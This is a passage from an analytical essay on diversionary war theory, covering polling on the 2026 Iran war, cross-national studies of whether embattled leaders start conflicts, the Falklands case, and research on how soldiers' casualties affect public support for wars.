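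Over the same months, the administration also imposed large tariffs and used lethal force against citizens protesting its immigration policy. Ramsay and Gallagher say that nobody can neatly separate the effects, so the fall in support proves little about the war. The lack of a rise is better evidence, because these other troubles could hardly have hidden a thirty-point gain, though they might have hidden a gain of two points.

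Support for the war itself started low and declined, although the pollsters asked different questions:

| Pollster | Dates (2026) | What people judged | Approve or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Feb 28 – Mar 2 | The current military action | 50% |
| CNN | Feb 28 – Mar 1 | The decision to take military action | 41% |
| Marist | Mar 2–4 | Military action | 44% |
| Quinnipiac | Mar 6–8 | The military action | 40% |
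| Reuters/Ipsos | Mar 27–29 | Military strikes against Iran | 35% |
| YouGov | Apr 7 | The war with Iran | 34% |
| YouGov | Apr 20 | The war with Iran | 31% |
| Quinnipiac | Released Jul 29 | The military action | 30% |
| Pew | Sep 28 – Oct 4 | Trump's handling of the military action | 33% |

The two Quinnipiac polls give the best comparison because the pollster repeated its question. Between the two, support fell by ten points in under five months. The word "war" seems to lower support compared with "military action". In the Pew poll, 65% disapproved (Hartig 2026, *Iran War Remains Deeply Unpopular*).

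Early support for the war was only a little higher than Trump's approval rating, as one would expect if most of the war's backers already supported him. By late April, 89% of Democrats, 66% of independents and 20% of Republicans opposed the war. In March, AP-NORC asked people how much they trusted Trump on nuclear weapons, on using force abroad and on relations with adversaries, and the results differed by only a point or two. Ramsay and Gallagher infer that people were giving their general opinion of Trump whatever the question. Baum's argument predicts this effect of polarisation.

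Trump also did little to prepare the public. A week into the war, 62% told Quinnipiac that the administration had not clearly explained its reasons, and 59% said that Iran had not posed an imminent threat. Before the war was two days old, 56% already expected a long conflict. Democrats objected from the beginning that Congress had not approved it. The war lacked nearly everything the two accounts of rallies call for: a threat that felt immediate, a persuasive explanation and an opposition party that held back its criticism.

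Some parts of the war were more popular than the war as a whole. Of those polled, 48% thought the killing of Khamenei and other leaders was justified and 43% disagreed, but this did not lead to approval of the president.

People also distinguished sharply between air strikes and an invasion. In the AP-NORC poll, 33% favoured air strikes on military targets in Iran and 39% opposed them, while 12% favoured sending ground troops and 62% opposed it. The question about ground troops came last, which may have exaggerated the difference. Still, keeping soldiers out of Iran probably limited how unpopular the war became. With few American deaths, Trump may have lost less support than he would have with many, but he did not gain any of the support a diversionary leader wants.

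One war cannot show that low-casualty wars never produce rallies. This one had a polarising president, a surprise start, no quick end and an enemy who could shut a vital shipping lane. A short, popular war against a widely feared enemy might have produced a rally, with or without AI.

### The June 2025 strikes and the Venezuela raid

Two smaller operations come closer to the quick success a leader might hope for. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, without losing anyone. Trump's approval had been falling from 50% at his inauguration that January. It levelled off at around 44% for a few months, then started falling again in the autumn, when a government shutdown began. The strikes may have helped slow the decline, but the only evidence is the timing.

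Trump said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear programme, but the public was divided. In a Fox News poll at the start of the 2026 war, 30% called the strikes mostly a success and 31% a failure, while 37% said it was too soon to tell.

In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, again without an American death. A Reuters poll of 1,248 adults afterwards put Trump's approval at 42%, up from 41%. The margin of error was almost three points, so the raid may have had no effect on his approval. If demonstrating competence were enough to win support, such a daring operation should have impressed voters.

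Presidents may also gain less support from each new operation. Several researchers have found that Americans are unlikely to rally behind a new use of force when the country is already at war. If safer weapons lead governments to fight more often, the rallies would probably become even smaller, which would weaken the incentive to start a war for political support.

### The midterm elections

In November 2026 the Republicans lost control of Congress in a landslide. Many commentators partly blamed the war, because it was unpopular and had pushed up fuel prices and the cost of living.

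It is hard to say how large that part was, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and Trump was unpopular before the war. Ramsay and Gallagher thought in August that opposition to the war was helping Democratic candidates beyond the normal midterm pattern, but that the size of the effect was not yet clear. Morris had warned earlier that the link between a president's approval and midterm results is weak. In his model, raising Trump's net approval by two points, from −19 to −17, would have saved the Republicans about one seat out of 37. By that estimate, a small rally would have made little difference. He also argued that the war broke two promises on which Trump had won office, to lower prices and to end foreign wars. He thought the voters most likely to leave were independents and moderate Republicans who had supported Trump for economic reasons.

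If Trump started the war to help his party, it was a bad choice. But a leader's motive depends on what the leader expected, and leaders can misjudge whether a war will rally support.

### Was the war a diversion?

Many people accused Trump of having this motive. The war began about a month after the release of the Epstein files, documents about Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender with whom Trump had associated. Social media users soon changed the campaign's official name, Operation Epic Fury, to "Operation Epstein Fury". A Washington Post investigation later found that pro-Iran accounts had helped spread the nickname, so its popularity is a poor guide to how many Americans believed the accusation.

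The administration gave other reasons for the war. It said it wanted to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, change its government and respond to the massacre of thousands of Iranian protesters, and it also spoke of taking Iran's oil. The nuclear argument fitted badly with Trump's earlier claim that the 2025 strikes had already destroyed Iran's nuclear programme. One would expect an unconvincing public case from a president starting a diversionary war, but also from one who wanted the oil, or who had decided to overthrow an old enemy and looked for arguments afterwards.

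There is evidence for motives unrelated to Epstein. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu lobbied Trump in early 2026 for a joint strike on Iran's leaders, and some reports described Israeli intelligence as decisive. The United States had also spent January and February assembling its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. None of this rules out a diversionary motive, because a president can have several reasons at once and the scandal might have affected the timing.

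The public argument for diversion rests mainly on that timing, as it does for Russia in 1904, but timing is weak evidence in a single case. Trump also faced low approval, a recent government shutdown and unpopular tariffs, so a war in almost any month would have followed some bad news. A better test is whether leaders start more conflicts when they are in trouble, which requires data on many leaders over many years.

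## Do leaders in trouble at home start more conflicts?

If leaders often fight to escape trouble at home, governments facing strikes, recessions or falling popularity should start more conflicts than secure ones. Political scientists have looked for this pattern since the early 1960s, but Patrick James, who has reviewed much of the research, wrote that seldom has "so much common sense in theory found so little support in practice."

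### The first studies and Levy's critique

Rudolph Rummel published one of the first large statistical studies of this question in 1963. He counted strikes, riots and coups within 77 countries in the mid-1950s, along with those countries' protests, threats and military clashes abroad, and found almost no relation between domestic and foreign conflict. Raymond Tanter's 1966 follow-up found only a weak relation.

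The political scientist Jack Levy blamed the design of such studies as much as the theory. In *Domestic Politics and War*, he complained that political scientists mostly left domestic politics out of their theories of war, although historians often wrote about it, and that the statistical work was "generally atheoretical and noncumulative". Levy (1989) developed the criticism in *The Diversionary Theory of War*, arguing that a correlation between unrest and war does not show which came first. Unrest may lead a government to fight, but war can also cause unrest, and a neighbour may attack a country because it is in turmoil.

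The theory also predicts diversion only under certain conditions. The idea that an outside enemy unites a group comes from the sociologists Georg Simmel and Lewis Coser, and Coser thought it held only for groups that already had some cohesion. In a country close to civil war, a foreign war may divide people further, as the First World War did in Russia. A study that averages over every country and every kind of unrest could therefore miss a real effect that occurs only in some cases.

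### American presidents

Much of the later research is about the United States, which has decades of approval polls and has used force often. Charles Ostrom and Brian Job (1986) studied when presidents used major force short of war between 1949 and 1976, and found that domestic conditions, including the president's approval and the economy, predicted these decisions better than the international situation did.

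Researchers often treat this study as the founding evidence for diversion, but it also found that presidents were more likely to use force when high approval gave them a "popularity buffer". That result points the other way, because a president who risks popularity on a military operation is behaving differently from one who uses an operation to win popularity back.

Clifton Morgan and Kenneth Bickers (1992) argued that presidents worry more about losing support within their own party than about their overall approval. They found that Cold War presidents were more likely to threaten or use force as support within their party fell. This makes sense if lapsed supporters are easier to win back than committed opponents. Gregory Hess and Athanasios Orphanides (1995) found a larger effect. Between 1953 and 1988, the chance that the United States would start a conflict was over 60% in years when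 a president could seek re-election and the economy was weak, and about 30% otherwise. But those two conditions coincided only a few times in the 36 years studied.

By contrast, James Meernik and Richard Waterman (1996) found little connection between domestic conditions and presidents' use of force, and called diversion by American presidents a myth. Joanne Gowa (1998) studied a much longer period, from 1870 to 1992, and found that the number of militarised disputes changed with American power and the world wars, but not with the election calendar or which party controlled the government. Benjamin Fordham later re-examined Gowa's question and did find domestic effects. He and Christopher Sarver had also argued that lists of militarised disputes are a poor record of when the United States uses force.

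Researchers disagree about what the existing studies found. Chiozza and Goemans (2003), in *Peace through Insecurity*, cite Morgan and Bickers among the studies that have had little success demonstrating diversion, but Kisangani and Pickering (2009), in *The Dividends of Diversion*, cite the same paper as evidence that it happens. The American record may be too short to settle the matter, since a study of 1949 to 1988 covers only eight presidents.

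### Leaders around the world

Chiozza and Goemans built a much larger sample of 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. Each observation is one leader in one year, so the United States appears twice in 1953, once for Truman and once for his successor, Eisenhower. Only Eisenhower started a crisis that year, with Guatemala. A sample with one observation per country per year would have mixed his decision with Truman's political situation.

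The authors also tried to separate cause from effect, in two steps:

1. They estimated each leader's risk of losing office, and each leader's propensity to start a crisis, from background facts such as the type of government, economic growth, and the leader's age and time in office.
2. They used these estimates to see how each affected the other.

To do this, they had to assume that some facts affect only a leader's risk of losing office and others affect only the decision to start a crisis. For example, they assumed that a leader's age affects only the risk of losing office, and that the number of bordering countries affects only the decision to start a crisis.

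Contrary to diversionary theory, leaders with a low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders with a high risk. On average, a leader had about a 1% chance of starting a crisis in any year. Leaders who were more prone to start a crisis were also more likely to lose office. The paper's main explanation for why democracies are more peaceful than autocracies is that their leaders are less secure.

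This study is the best single piece of evidence against a general diversionary motive, but the risk it estimates depends mostly on things that change slowly, such as the type of government and how long leaders in that country usually last. A scandal that destroys a president's popularity in a month would hardly change the estimate. So the study is better evidence about leaders in insecure jobs than about leaders in sudden trouble.

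The economic results are also less clear. Among leaders with the same risk of losing office, slower growth was associated with more crises, as the theory predicts. But slower growth also made leaders less secure, which made them more cautious, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Kisangani and Pickering reached a different conclusion after studying 140 countries' domestic unrest, economic performance and military interventions abroad between 1950 and 1996. They found that mature democracies were more likely than non-democracies to use force as a diversion and to benefit from it. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a country that seldom fights may still fight more often when its government is in trouble.

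Other researchers disagree on this question. Some, including Christopher Gelpi and Graeme Davies, agree that democracies divert more. One reason could be that elected leaders cannot simply lock up protesters. Others, including Ross Miller, find that autocracies divert more, and Birger Heldt found no difference. In *Rivalry and diversionary uses of force*, Mitchell and Prins (2004) argue that democratic leaders have the strongest incentives to divert but the fewest opportunities, because foreigners can easily see when a democratic government is in trouble. This could reconcile some of these findings.

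Their main finding was that high inflation made a country more likely to start a dispute with an established rival and less likely to start one with any other country. A leader who wants a conflict probably needs an enemy the public already recognises and an old dispute to reopen.

Autocrats also need support, though from fewer people. In *When Is Domestic Political Unrest Related to International Conflict?*, Nicholls and Huth studied Japan's disputes between 1890 and 1941, including military threats, concessions in negotiations and the escalation of confrontations. They found strong evidence that unrest leads to conflict only when it threatens leaders' support among the groups they depend on.

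In many autocracies, the army is the group that matters most. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, argues that a leader who fears a coup has options besides conflict abroad, such as reorganising the armed forces so that no part of them can easily seize power. A leader who has done this has less reason to start a conflict abroad and less ability to fight one. Autocrats can also buy officers' loyalty with allowances. Pickering and Kisangani (2010), in *Diversionary Despots?*, divide autocracies into three types with different incentives to use force.

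Some of the most recent evidence comes from a single conflict rather than a comparison of countries. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises a study of military action in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, during the seven years before Russia's full-scale invasion. The results suggest diversion "by proxy", in which a government uses fighting by forces it supports to win approval at home. Like drones, proxies let a government fight while risking few of its own soldiers.

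### Why a real motive could be missing from the data

The studies rarely measure the same thing, which probably explains some of the disagreement:

| Study | Sign of trouble | Conflict counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrom and Job | Approval, economy | Major US uses of force short of war | Domestic conditions matter, but high approval makes force more likely |
| Morgan and Bickers | Approval within the president's party | US threats and uses of force | More as approval falls |
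| Gowa | Elections, party control | US militarised disputes | No link |
| Chiozza and Goemans | Estimated risk of losing office | Starting an international crisis | Less as the risk rises |
| Kisangani and Pickering | Unrest, economic performance | Military intervention abroad | More, especially in mature democracies |
| Mitchell and Prins | Inflation | Starting a militarised dispute | More with rivals, less with others |
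| Nicholls and Huth | Unrest among important groups | Japanese threats and escalation | More |

A second difficulty is that leaders need a dispute serious enough to justify force, or the public may suspect a diversion. If such disputes are rare, a leader in trouble at home may want a war but never find a plausible reason to start one.

Other governments can also make diversionary conflicts rarer. Alastair Smith argued in 1996 that potential targets notice when a leader would gain from a conflict and try to avoid giving the leader one. David Clark applied the idea to the United States in 2003. Researchers call this strategic avoidance, and it could hide the effect they are looking for. Suppose other countries provoke a secure leader ten times in a decade, and the leader responds with force to one provocation in five. They provoke a leader in trouble only four times, but that leader responds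 with force to half of the provocations. Both leaders use force twice, so the data show no difference between them, although the second was much readier to fight.

There is some evidence that governments avoid confronting leaders who are in trouble at home. Brett Ashley Leeds and David Davis studied 18 democracies between 1952 and 1988 and found that other states were less likely to start disputes with politically vulnerable leaders. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, applied their earlier method to the targets of crises and found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to be targets. They argue that such leaders can demand a better deal, as in the bargaining model, so challengers have less to gain.

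But the same study found that becoming a target did not help leaders keep office. Without that benefit, other governments would have no diversionary motive to fear. They might avoid insecure leaders for another reason, such as preferring to wait and deal with a successor. Smith's theory is also hard to test with the study's method, which could detect only a straight-line relationship, because he expected a curved one.

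Strategic avoidance therefore explains why a diversionary motive might be hard to see, but it is not evidence that the motive exists. It also protects only countries that can stay out of disputes, and a government cannot do that just by being conciliatory when the dispute is over its own territory or nuclear programme.

### The Falklands War

On April 2, 1982, Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims and calls the Malvinas. The country was in a deep recession, and three days earlier a large crowd had demonstrated against the regime. The landing killed one Argentine and no British soldiers, but Britain then sent a fleet, and about 650 Argentines and 255 British servicemen died before Argentina surrendered in June. General Leopoldo Galtieri, the president, lost power within days.

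Political scientists have long used Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands as the textbook case of diversionary war. In *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands*, Oakes (2006) argues that governments facing unrest choose among several responses, and that those that can neither afford reforms nor rely on repression are left with conflict abroad. Oakes places Argentina's government in that group.

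Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, tested the theory on the Falklands and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus, two cases it should explain easily. If diversion cannot explain the cases that seem to fit it best, it is less likely to explain the rest. Fravel found little support for it in either case. Turkey had an obvious external reason to invade, because a coup backed by Greece had overthrown the Cypriot government five days earlier.

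Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino (2019), in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?*, add evidence from an official inquiry that questioned the Argentine leaders under oath after the war. Argentina declassified thousands of the inquiry's documents in 2012. Three findings count against diversion:

- The junta, the three commanders who ruled the country, took the formal decision on January 5, at least two months before the public mood worsened. They had planned to land in mid-May and moved the date forward when a confrontation with Britain escalated on another island, South Georgia.
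- The military had taken similar risks when it was popular. In December 1978, months after Argentina won the football World Cup and with the economy recovering, it sent a fleet to seize islands from Chile. A storm stopped the operation 20 nautical miles from the coast, and the Pope then mediated.
- Nobody planned a publicity campaign. The economy minister learned of the invasion after it had happened, and the interior minister heard only a few hours before.

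The paper argues that Argentina's long decline explains the war better. It relies on prospect theory, the psychological theory that people take bigger risks to recover a loss than to make a gain. Argentines had learned at school about the loss of the islands, and the commanders decided with almost no outside advice.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the story, in which the generals sent the marines in response to a demonstration, but it leaves some room for domestic motives. The witnesses were explaining a lost war to an inquiry into who was responsible, so they had a strong incentive not to admit that they had fought it for popularity. The dates and planning documents are more trustworthy than their accounts of their motives. The recession came before the decision, although the demonstration came after it, and the armed forces had removed the previous president in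 December 1981 after less than nine months in office.

In 1978 the navy's commander proposed invading the Falklands and the other two members of the junta voted against it, but in 1982 all three were in favour. Schenoni and colleagues mention a possible reason for the change, which other historians have proposed. Galtieri may have agreed to the navy's invasion plans in return for its support for his presidency. If so, he did use the war to strengthen his position at home, but the people he needed to please were admirals. This would fit the Japanese evidence about important supporters, though many researchers would not count it as diversion.

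### Other ways out of trouble

Leaders in trouble at home usually have less dangerous options than war. Fordham (1998) found that Republican presidents were more likely to use force when unemployment was high, and Democrats when inflation was high. He argued that Republicans disliked the usual economic remedies for unemployment and Democrats disliked those for inflation. Brulé (2006) linked disputes to a weak economy combined with opposition in Congress, which makes it harder for a president to pass economic measures. Both findings suggest that presidents used force in place of economic policies they disliked or could not pass.

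Leaders in trouble can also turn to hostile talk or, mainly in autocracies, repression. China's dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands flares up after long quiet periods, and some researchers link the flare-ups to embarrassments at home, including the 2012 scandal around Bo Xilai, a senior Communist Party politician. But Japan's government also bought some of the islands that September, which would have angered China anyway. Ending a war may help a leader too. Chávez found in 2022 that American presidents gain about as much approval from ending a conflict as from starting one.

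War compares badly with these alternatives. Oakes, in *Diversionary War* (2012), concludes that wars between states are an "ineffectual" way of managing unrest and that conflicts short of war are "counterproductive". The second finding matters more here because drones and missiles make small operations especially easy to start. A leader who launches one to calm unrest may well make the unrest worse, though leaders do not always know what works.

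### Which leaders might still do it

On this evidence, the average leader in trouble at home is no more likely to start a conflict than a secure one, and may be less likely. The case for diversion is stronger for some leaders, especially those who have an established rival and a failing economy, or who are losing their essential supporters.

The opponent's strength may matter as well. *Diversion for All? Domestic Political Problems and Relative Power* mainly predicts that domestic problems make a weak state more likely to attack a strong one, which is nearly the reverse of Hinton's worry about rich countries invading small ones. Leaders' own attitudes matter too. According to *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ for Hawks and Doves*, only leaders who are comfortable with using force find a crisis attractive, and hawks and doves should differ most when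 they are secure in office.

Elections could make leaders more or less willing to fight. Hess and Orphanides found the most conflict when a president could still be re-elected, but Gaubatz (1991) found that democracies get into wars more often early in the electoral cycle. Sahuguet and Zanardi (2015) argue that fear of losing office restrains elected leaders, so those in their last permitted term should be more willing to fight. The war on Iran fits this argument better than Hess and Orphanides's finding, because Trump could not run again, though a president's party still has elections to win.

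A small military operation may be most likely to help a leader when an election is close. In June 1981, three weeks before an Israeli election, Menachem Begin ordered an air strike that destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor without losing a pilot. His party finished about 10,000 votes ahead of its main rival. Israel had serious security reasons for the strike, and nobody can say whether it changed the result, but with a margin that small, it could have done so by changing relatively few votes.

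Insecure leaders have been reluctant to start crises, but that may change if soldiers become safer. Chiozza and Goemans, whose data end in 1992, before armed drones, suggest that these leaders held back because they could lose their jobs over a crisis. If they feared the public's reaction to dead soldiers, weapons that prevent those deaths would remove the restraint on the leaders it had affected most. If they feared defeat, expense or a long war, making soldiers safer would change much less.

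## Do soldiers' deaths hold leaders back?

To learn whether soldiers' deaths restrain leaders, researchers have mostly studied casualty sensitivity, which is how far public support for a war falls as the country's own soldiers die. Support usually falls as a war goes on and the deaths add up, but researchers disagree about whether the deaths cause the fall. They know much less about whether the prospect of deaths stops leaders from starting wars.

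### Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan

John Mueller, who also began the research on rallies, compared polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars in a 1973 book. He estimated that support for either war dropped by about 15 percentage points every time American casualties grew tenfold (quoted in Miller 2007). Going from 1,000 casualties to 10,000 therefore reduced support as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. Mueller's explanation, quoted in Bet On It's *Mueller on Iraq*, is that a war quickly loses its reluctant supporters, and those who remain are harder to put off.

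In *War, Casualties, and Public Opinion*, Gartner and Segura (1998) reworked Mueller's data and thought he had relied too heavily on the running total of casualties. A running total can only go up, so it will correlate with anything else that changes steadily over time, including boredom or disillusionment with the war. They found that recent deaths also helped to explain opinion in periods when casualties were accelerating. In a 1997 study with Michael Wilkening, they had found that during the Vietnam War, Californians in counties with more deaths were less likely to support the president's policy, especially early in the war.

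In the Iraq War, by contrast, Bahador and Walker found that total deaths explained the fall in support better than recent ones, whether the fighting was escalating or easing. Their paper, *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?*, analysed more than 400 polls from the war's first six years. Gartner and Segura's later book, *Costly Calculations* (2021), offers a theory that could fit both results. They propose that people judge a war by the total casualties they expect by its end. At the start, people have little to base that estimate on except the latest deaths, but later the total is a better guide.

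The same number of deaths does not reduce public support equally in every war. American support for the war in Iraq fell much faster than it had for the wars in Korea and Vietnam, although only about 1,500 Americans had died in combat in Iraq by early 2005. More than 10,000 had died in Vietnam by the eve of the Tet Offensive, the communist attack on South Vietnam's cities in early 1968, yet History News Network reports that a clear majority still wanted to continue or escalate the war.

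The best evidence that deaths themselves change opinion comes from Afghanistan. *Losing on the Home Front* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2023) uses surveys conducted between 2007 and 2011 with 26,776 people in nine countries that had troops there. The surveys asked whether American and NATO troops should stay until the situation was stable or leave as soon as possible. Within each country and year, whether an interview fell just before or just after a soldier's death was largely chance, so the paper compares the answers given before and after.

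Each soldier from a respondent's own country killed by the enemy in the past week raised support for withdrawal by 0.8 percentage points, from an average of about 54%. Deaths in allied armies had a quarter to a third of that effect. Accidental deaths had no measurable effect, which suggests that people aren't reacting simply to the loss of life. Fetzer and colleagues think a combat death also makes people believe the war is going badly. But newspapers also covered accidents less, and coverage seems to matter a great deal. When a major sports match dominated the news around the time of a death, the death had no detectable effect on opinion.

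### What Iraq cost George W. Bush

A leader who starts a war to stay in office cares more about votes than about support for the war. Karol and Miguel, in *The Electoral Cost of War*, estimated how many votes George W. Bush lost in the 2004 presidential election because of Iraq War casualties. About 1,100 Americans had died by then, including some military contractors, and about 8,500 had been wounded. The researchers compared each state's casualties per head with the change in Bush's vote share there between 2000 and 2004.

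Each additional casualty per 100,000 state residents was associated with a loss of 0.6 points in Bush's 2004 vote share. The average state had 3.39 casualties per 100,000, so the average loss was about two points. Karol and Miguel calculated that without the casualties Bush would have won 52.6% of the national vote instead of 50.8% and carried four more states (New Hampshire, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin).

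States with many casualties might have been turning against Bush for other reasons. To check, Karol and Miguel looked at casualties from the months after the election, which could not have influenced it. States with more of these later casualties had not swung further against him, which makes it more likely that the earlier casualties did lose him votes. Fetzer and colleagues still think that a comparison between states cannot rule out hidden differences. Such a comparison also cannot detect effects that were the same across the whole country, so the war as a whole may have lost Bush more than two points or even helped him.

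The loss was close to zero in the South and largest in states where Bush was already unpopular. It appeared at the state level but not the county level. Karol and Miguel found that nearly half of the home-state articles about a soldier's death came from newspapers outside the soldier's own media market, so people across the state would have heard about it.

Gartner and Segura found that voters in the 2006 congressional elections punished members of Congress whose districts had lost a disproportionate number of soldiers in the preceding weeks, according to UC Davis' *War Casualties and the Presidential Election*. Musgrave's *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share* reports an estimate that, in that year's Senate races, a two-standard-deviation rise in a county's casualty count lowered the Republican incumbent's vote share by more than two points. Most counties, however, had not yet lost a soldier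 in Iraq.

These losses are real but small for a war with almost 10,000 casualties. If the relationship Karol and Miguel found held in 2026, the 23 deaths and 865 wounded in the Iran war would have reduced the Republicans' national vote share by less than 0.2 percentage points. By that estimate, the casualties explain very little of the party's defeat in the midterms.

A diversionary leader may be more politically vulnerable to casualties than Bush's successors were, though, because that leader would have started the war. Karol and Miguel cite a 1990 study which found that casualties lower a president's approval more when the president began the war than when he inherited it.

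### Do deaths matter less than success or party?

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that the public will accept deaths in a war it expects to win. *Iraq the vote* (Gelpi, Reifler and Feaver 2007), which used a survey from the 2004 election, found that the number of casualties people would tolerate depended mainly on whether they expected the war to succeed. Whether they thought it had been right to start the war mattered more for how they voted.

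Their theory fits Vietnam well. American news organisations portrayed the Tet Offensive as a major defeat, and Gelpi and Feaver calculated that the effect of casualties on support tripled afterwards. The share of Americans who named casualties as the most disturbing thing about the war rose from 31% in a Harris poll in mid-1967 to 44% within a month of Tet.

One weakness of this account is that expectations of success are hard to separate from support for a war. People may say that a war will succeed because they support it. Deaths can also make people pessimistic, as the Afghan evidence suggests, so a theory that treats expected success as the real cause of support may understate the effect of deaths. Louis Klarevas challenged the use of the Iraq polls to support this account, and he debated the issue in print with Gelpi and Reifler.

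Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, doubts that most people weigh the costs of war against its benefits at all. He studied opinion during the Second World War and the Iraq War and concluded that the conventional story, in which the public grows weary as deaths mount, was wrong, according to Good Authority's *Public opinion dynamics during wartime*. He argues that attacks on the country such as Pearl Harbor do affect opinion, but that support for war mostly follows the "ebb and flow" of ordinary political conflict, as quoted in MIT Political Science's *Research from Prof. Adam Berinsky's 2009 book In the Time of War*. In his view, people take the same side as the politicians they trust.

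Berinsky also ran an experiment in which 4,019 American adults read about a possible intervention in South Korea. Their support was 12 to 22 points higher when both parties backed the intervention than when both opposed it. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualty rate had a smaller effect, moving support by 5 to 12 points.

Baum and Groeling (2010), in *Reality Asserts Itself*, suggest that presidents lose influence over public opinion about a war as it goes on. At the start, the president knows far more than the public and can largely shape what people believe about how the war is going. As people learn more, it becomes harder to persuade them that the war is going well when it is not. A leader who expects a short war could hope to finish it before that happens.

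### What each account predicts for a war with few deaths

If Mueller is right, low-casualty weapons should preserve a lot of support for a war, but only if they prevent nearly all casualties. In a war that would otherwise cause 10,000 casualties, his formula implies that halving them would preserve only about 4.5 points of support, whereas cutting them to 100 would preserve 30. Slightly better protection would therefore hardly change a leader's calculation. However, the formula comes from two long wars with tens of thousands of American dead, and it may not work for very small numbers of casualties.

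If Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler are right, keeping soldiers safer makes much less difference. The public would still turn against a war that looked like a failure, even if nobody on its own side had died. Weapons that keep soldiers out of danger would help a leader mainly by making victory more likely. They could also hide a failure for a while, because deaths are one of the main signs the public uses to judge how a war is going.

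Berinsky argues that soldiers' deaths have little direct effect on public support for a war. If so, removing them would matter mostly by changing how opposition politicians behave. These politicians tend to attack a war when they see something to gain, and deaths give them an obvious reason. Without deaths, more of them might stay quiet, and Richard Brody thought that this silence produced rallies around a leader. But they can find other reasons to attack, as Democrats did over the Iran war.

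In all three accounts, then, fewer deaths would help a leader somewhat, but the benefit is large only in Mueller's. None of them implies that a low-casualty war would be popular, since avoiding deaths can prevent a loss of support without increasing support.

### Who does the dying

Deaths may restrain a government less if they fall on people with little political influence. In *Invisible Inequality*, Kriner and Shen traced more than 500,000 American casualties, from the Second World War to Afghanistan, to their home communities. For the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, they compared typical family incomes in the quarter of counties with the highest casualty rates to those in all other counties. For Iraq and Afghanistan, they compared smaller areas that had many deaths to those that had none.

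| War | How much poorer the high-casualty communities were (in 2000 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Second World War | No gap |
| Korea | $5,500 |
| Vietnam | $8,200 |
| Iraq and Afghanistan | More than $11,000 |

The wounded showed a similar pattern. The poorest three-tenths of communities had 4,573 soldiers wounded in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with 2,995 for the richest three-tenths. These figures are for communities, so the soldiers themselves may not have been poor, although Kriner and Shen think it likely that they were.

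Many Americans don't know that poorer areas suffer more of the deaths. In a 2011 survey, 45% thought that rich and poor areas shared the deaths equally, about as many as thought that poorer areas had more. Among Republicans, 57% believed that the sacrifice was shared, compared with 30% of Democrats. In two survey experiments in Kriner and Shen's *Reassessing American Casualty Sensitivity*, people who learned about the inequality became less willing to accept casualties. Kriner and Shen hope that wider knowledge of it could act as a "democratic brake" on unwise wars. *Unequal Sacrifice*, a review of their earlier book in The Nation, called their faith in open discussion "profoundly naïve".

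The figures on the wounded also suggest that saving soldiers' lives can make a war's human toll less visible. More than seven Americans were wounded in Iraq and Afghanistan for every one killed, a much higher ratio than in earlier wars, and Kriner and Shen found that the public pays less attention to the wounded than to the dead. Drones would leave even fewer casualties for the public to notice, since their pilots are neither killed nor wounded.

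### The draft

The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973. In *Drafting Support for War*, Horowitz and Levendusky (2011) describe a survey experiment in which Americans were less willing to support a war if it would involve a draft. The effect appeared in several settings, and Horowitz and Levendusky attribute it to self-interest, because a draft makes people worry about themselves and their families.

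Kriner and Shen ran a similar experiment in February 2011, described in Peace Science Digest. Respondents read that North Korea was threatening to invade South Korea and that the United States might send troops. As Kriner and Shen expected, a draft mattered more to Democrats than to Republicans, whose support for sending troops hardly changed. Democrats' support fell, but by less if they read that the draft would share the burden more equally.

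Even before armed drones arrived, the volunteer army had weakened the restraint that soldiers' deaths place on leaders. Most American families could support a war without expecting a relative to fight in it. Volunteer armies also tended to suffer far fewer casualties than conscript armies in wars between states, according to *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties* (Horowitz, Simpson and Stam, 2011).

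The volunteer army does not fully explain the unequal burden, because the burden was already unequal in Korea and Vietnam, which were draft wars. The volunteer army also did not completely remove the restraint that soldiers' deaths place on leaders. Mueller found that support for the Iraq war fell as deaths rose, as it had in the draft wars, even though the dead in Iraq were volunteers and reservists. Drones and AI weapons could remove much of the remaining restraint.

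### Ending wars and preventing them

Almost all of this research is about wars already under way. It is good evidence that soldiers' deaths make people want to leave a war, and the deaths may sometimes help to end one. The Dutch government collapsed in 2010 over whether to stay in Afghanistan, and François Hollande won the French presidency in 2012 after promising to bring the troops home. But governments can resist the pressure for a long time. On average, a majority of respondents in Fetzer and colleagues' surveys wanted to withdraw from Afghanistan between 2007 and 2011, but the coalition's operations there continued until 2021.

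A leader decides whether to start a diversionary war before anyone has died, so deaths can prevent the war only if the leader expects them. Polls taken during wars provide little evidence of this effect, because they can't cover the wars that leaders avoided for fear of casualties. If leaders do avoid such wars, the ones that researchers can study are disproportionately those in which the leader expected few deaths or a tolerant public, which would make fear of casualties look like a weaker restraint than it is.

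Hypothetical scenarios avoid this problem, but they measure the public's stated views rather than leaders' decisions, and their results conflict. Berinsky's respondents cared somewhat about the reasons for using force and the likely casualties, while an experiment Tanisha Fazal published in 2021, about a possible deployment to Syria, found no relationship between the number of casualties and support for it.

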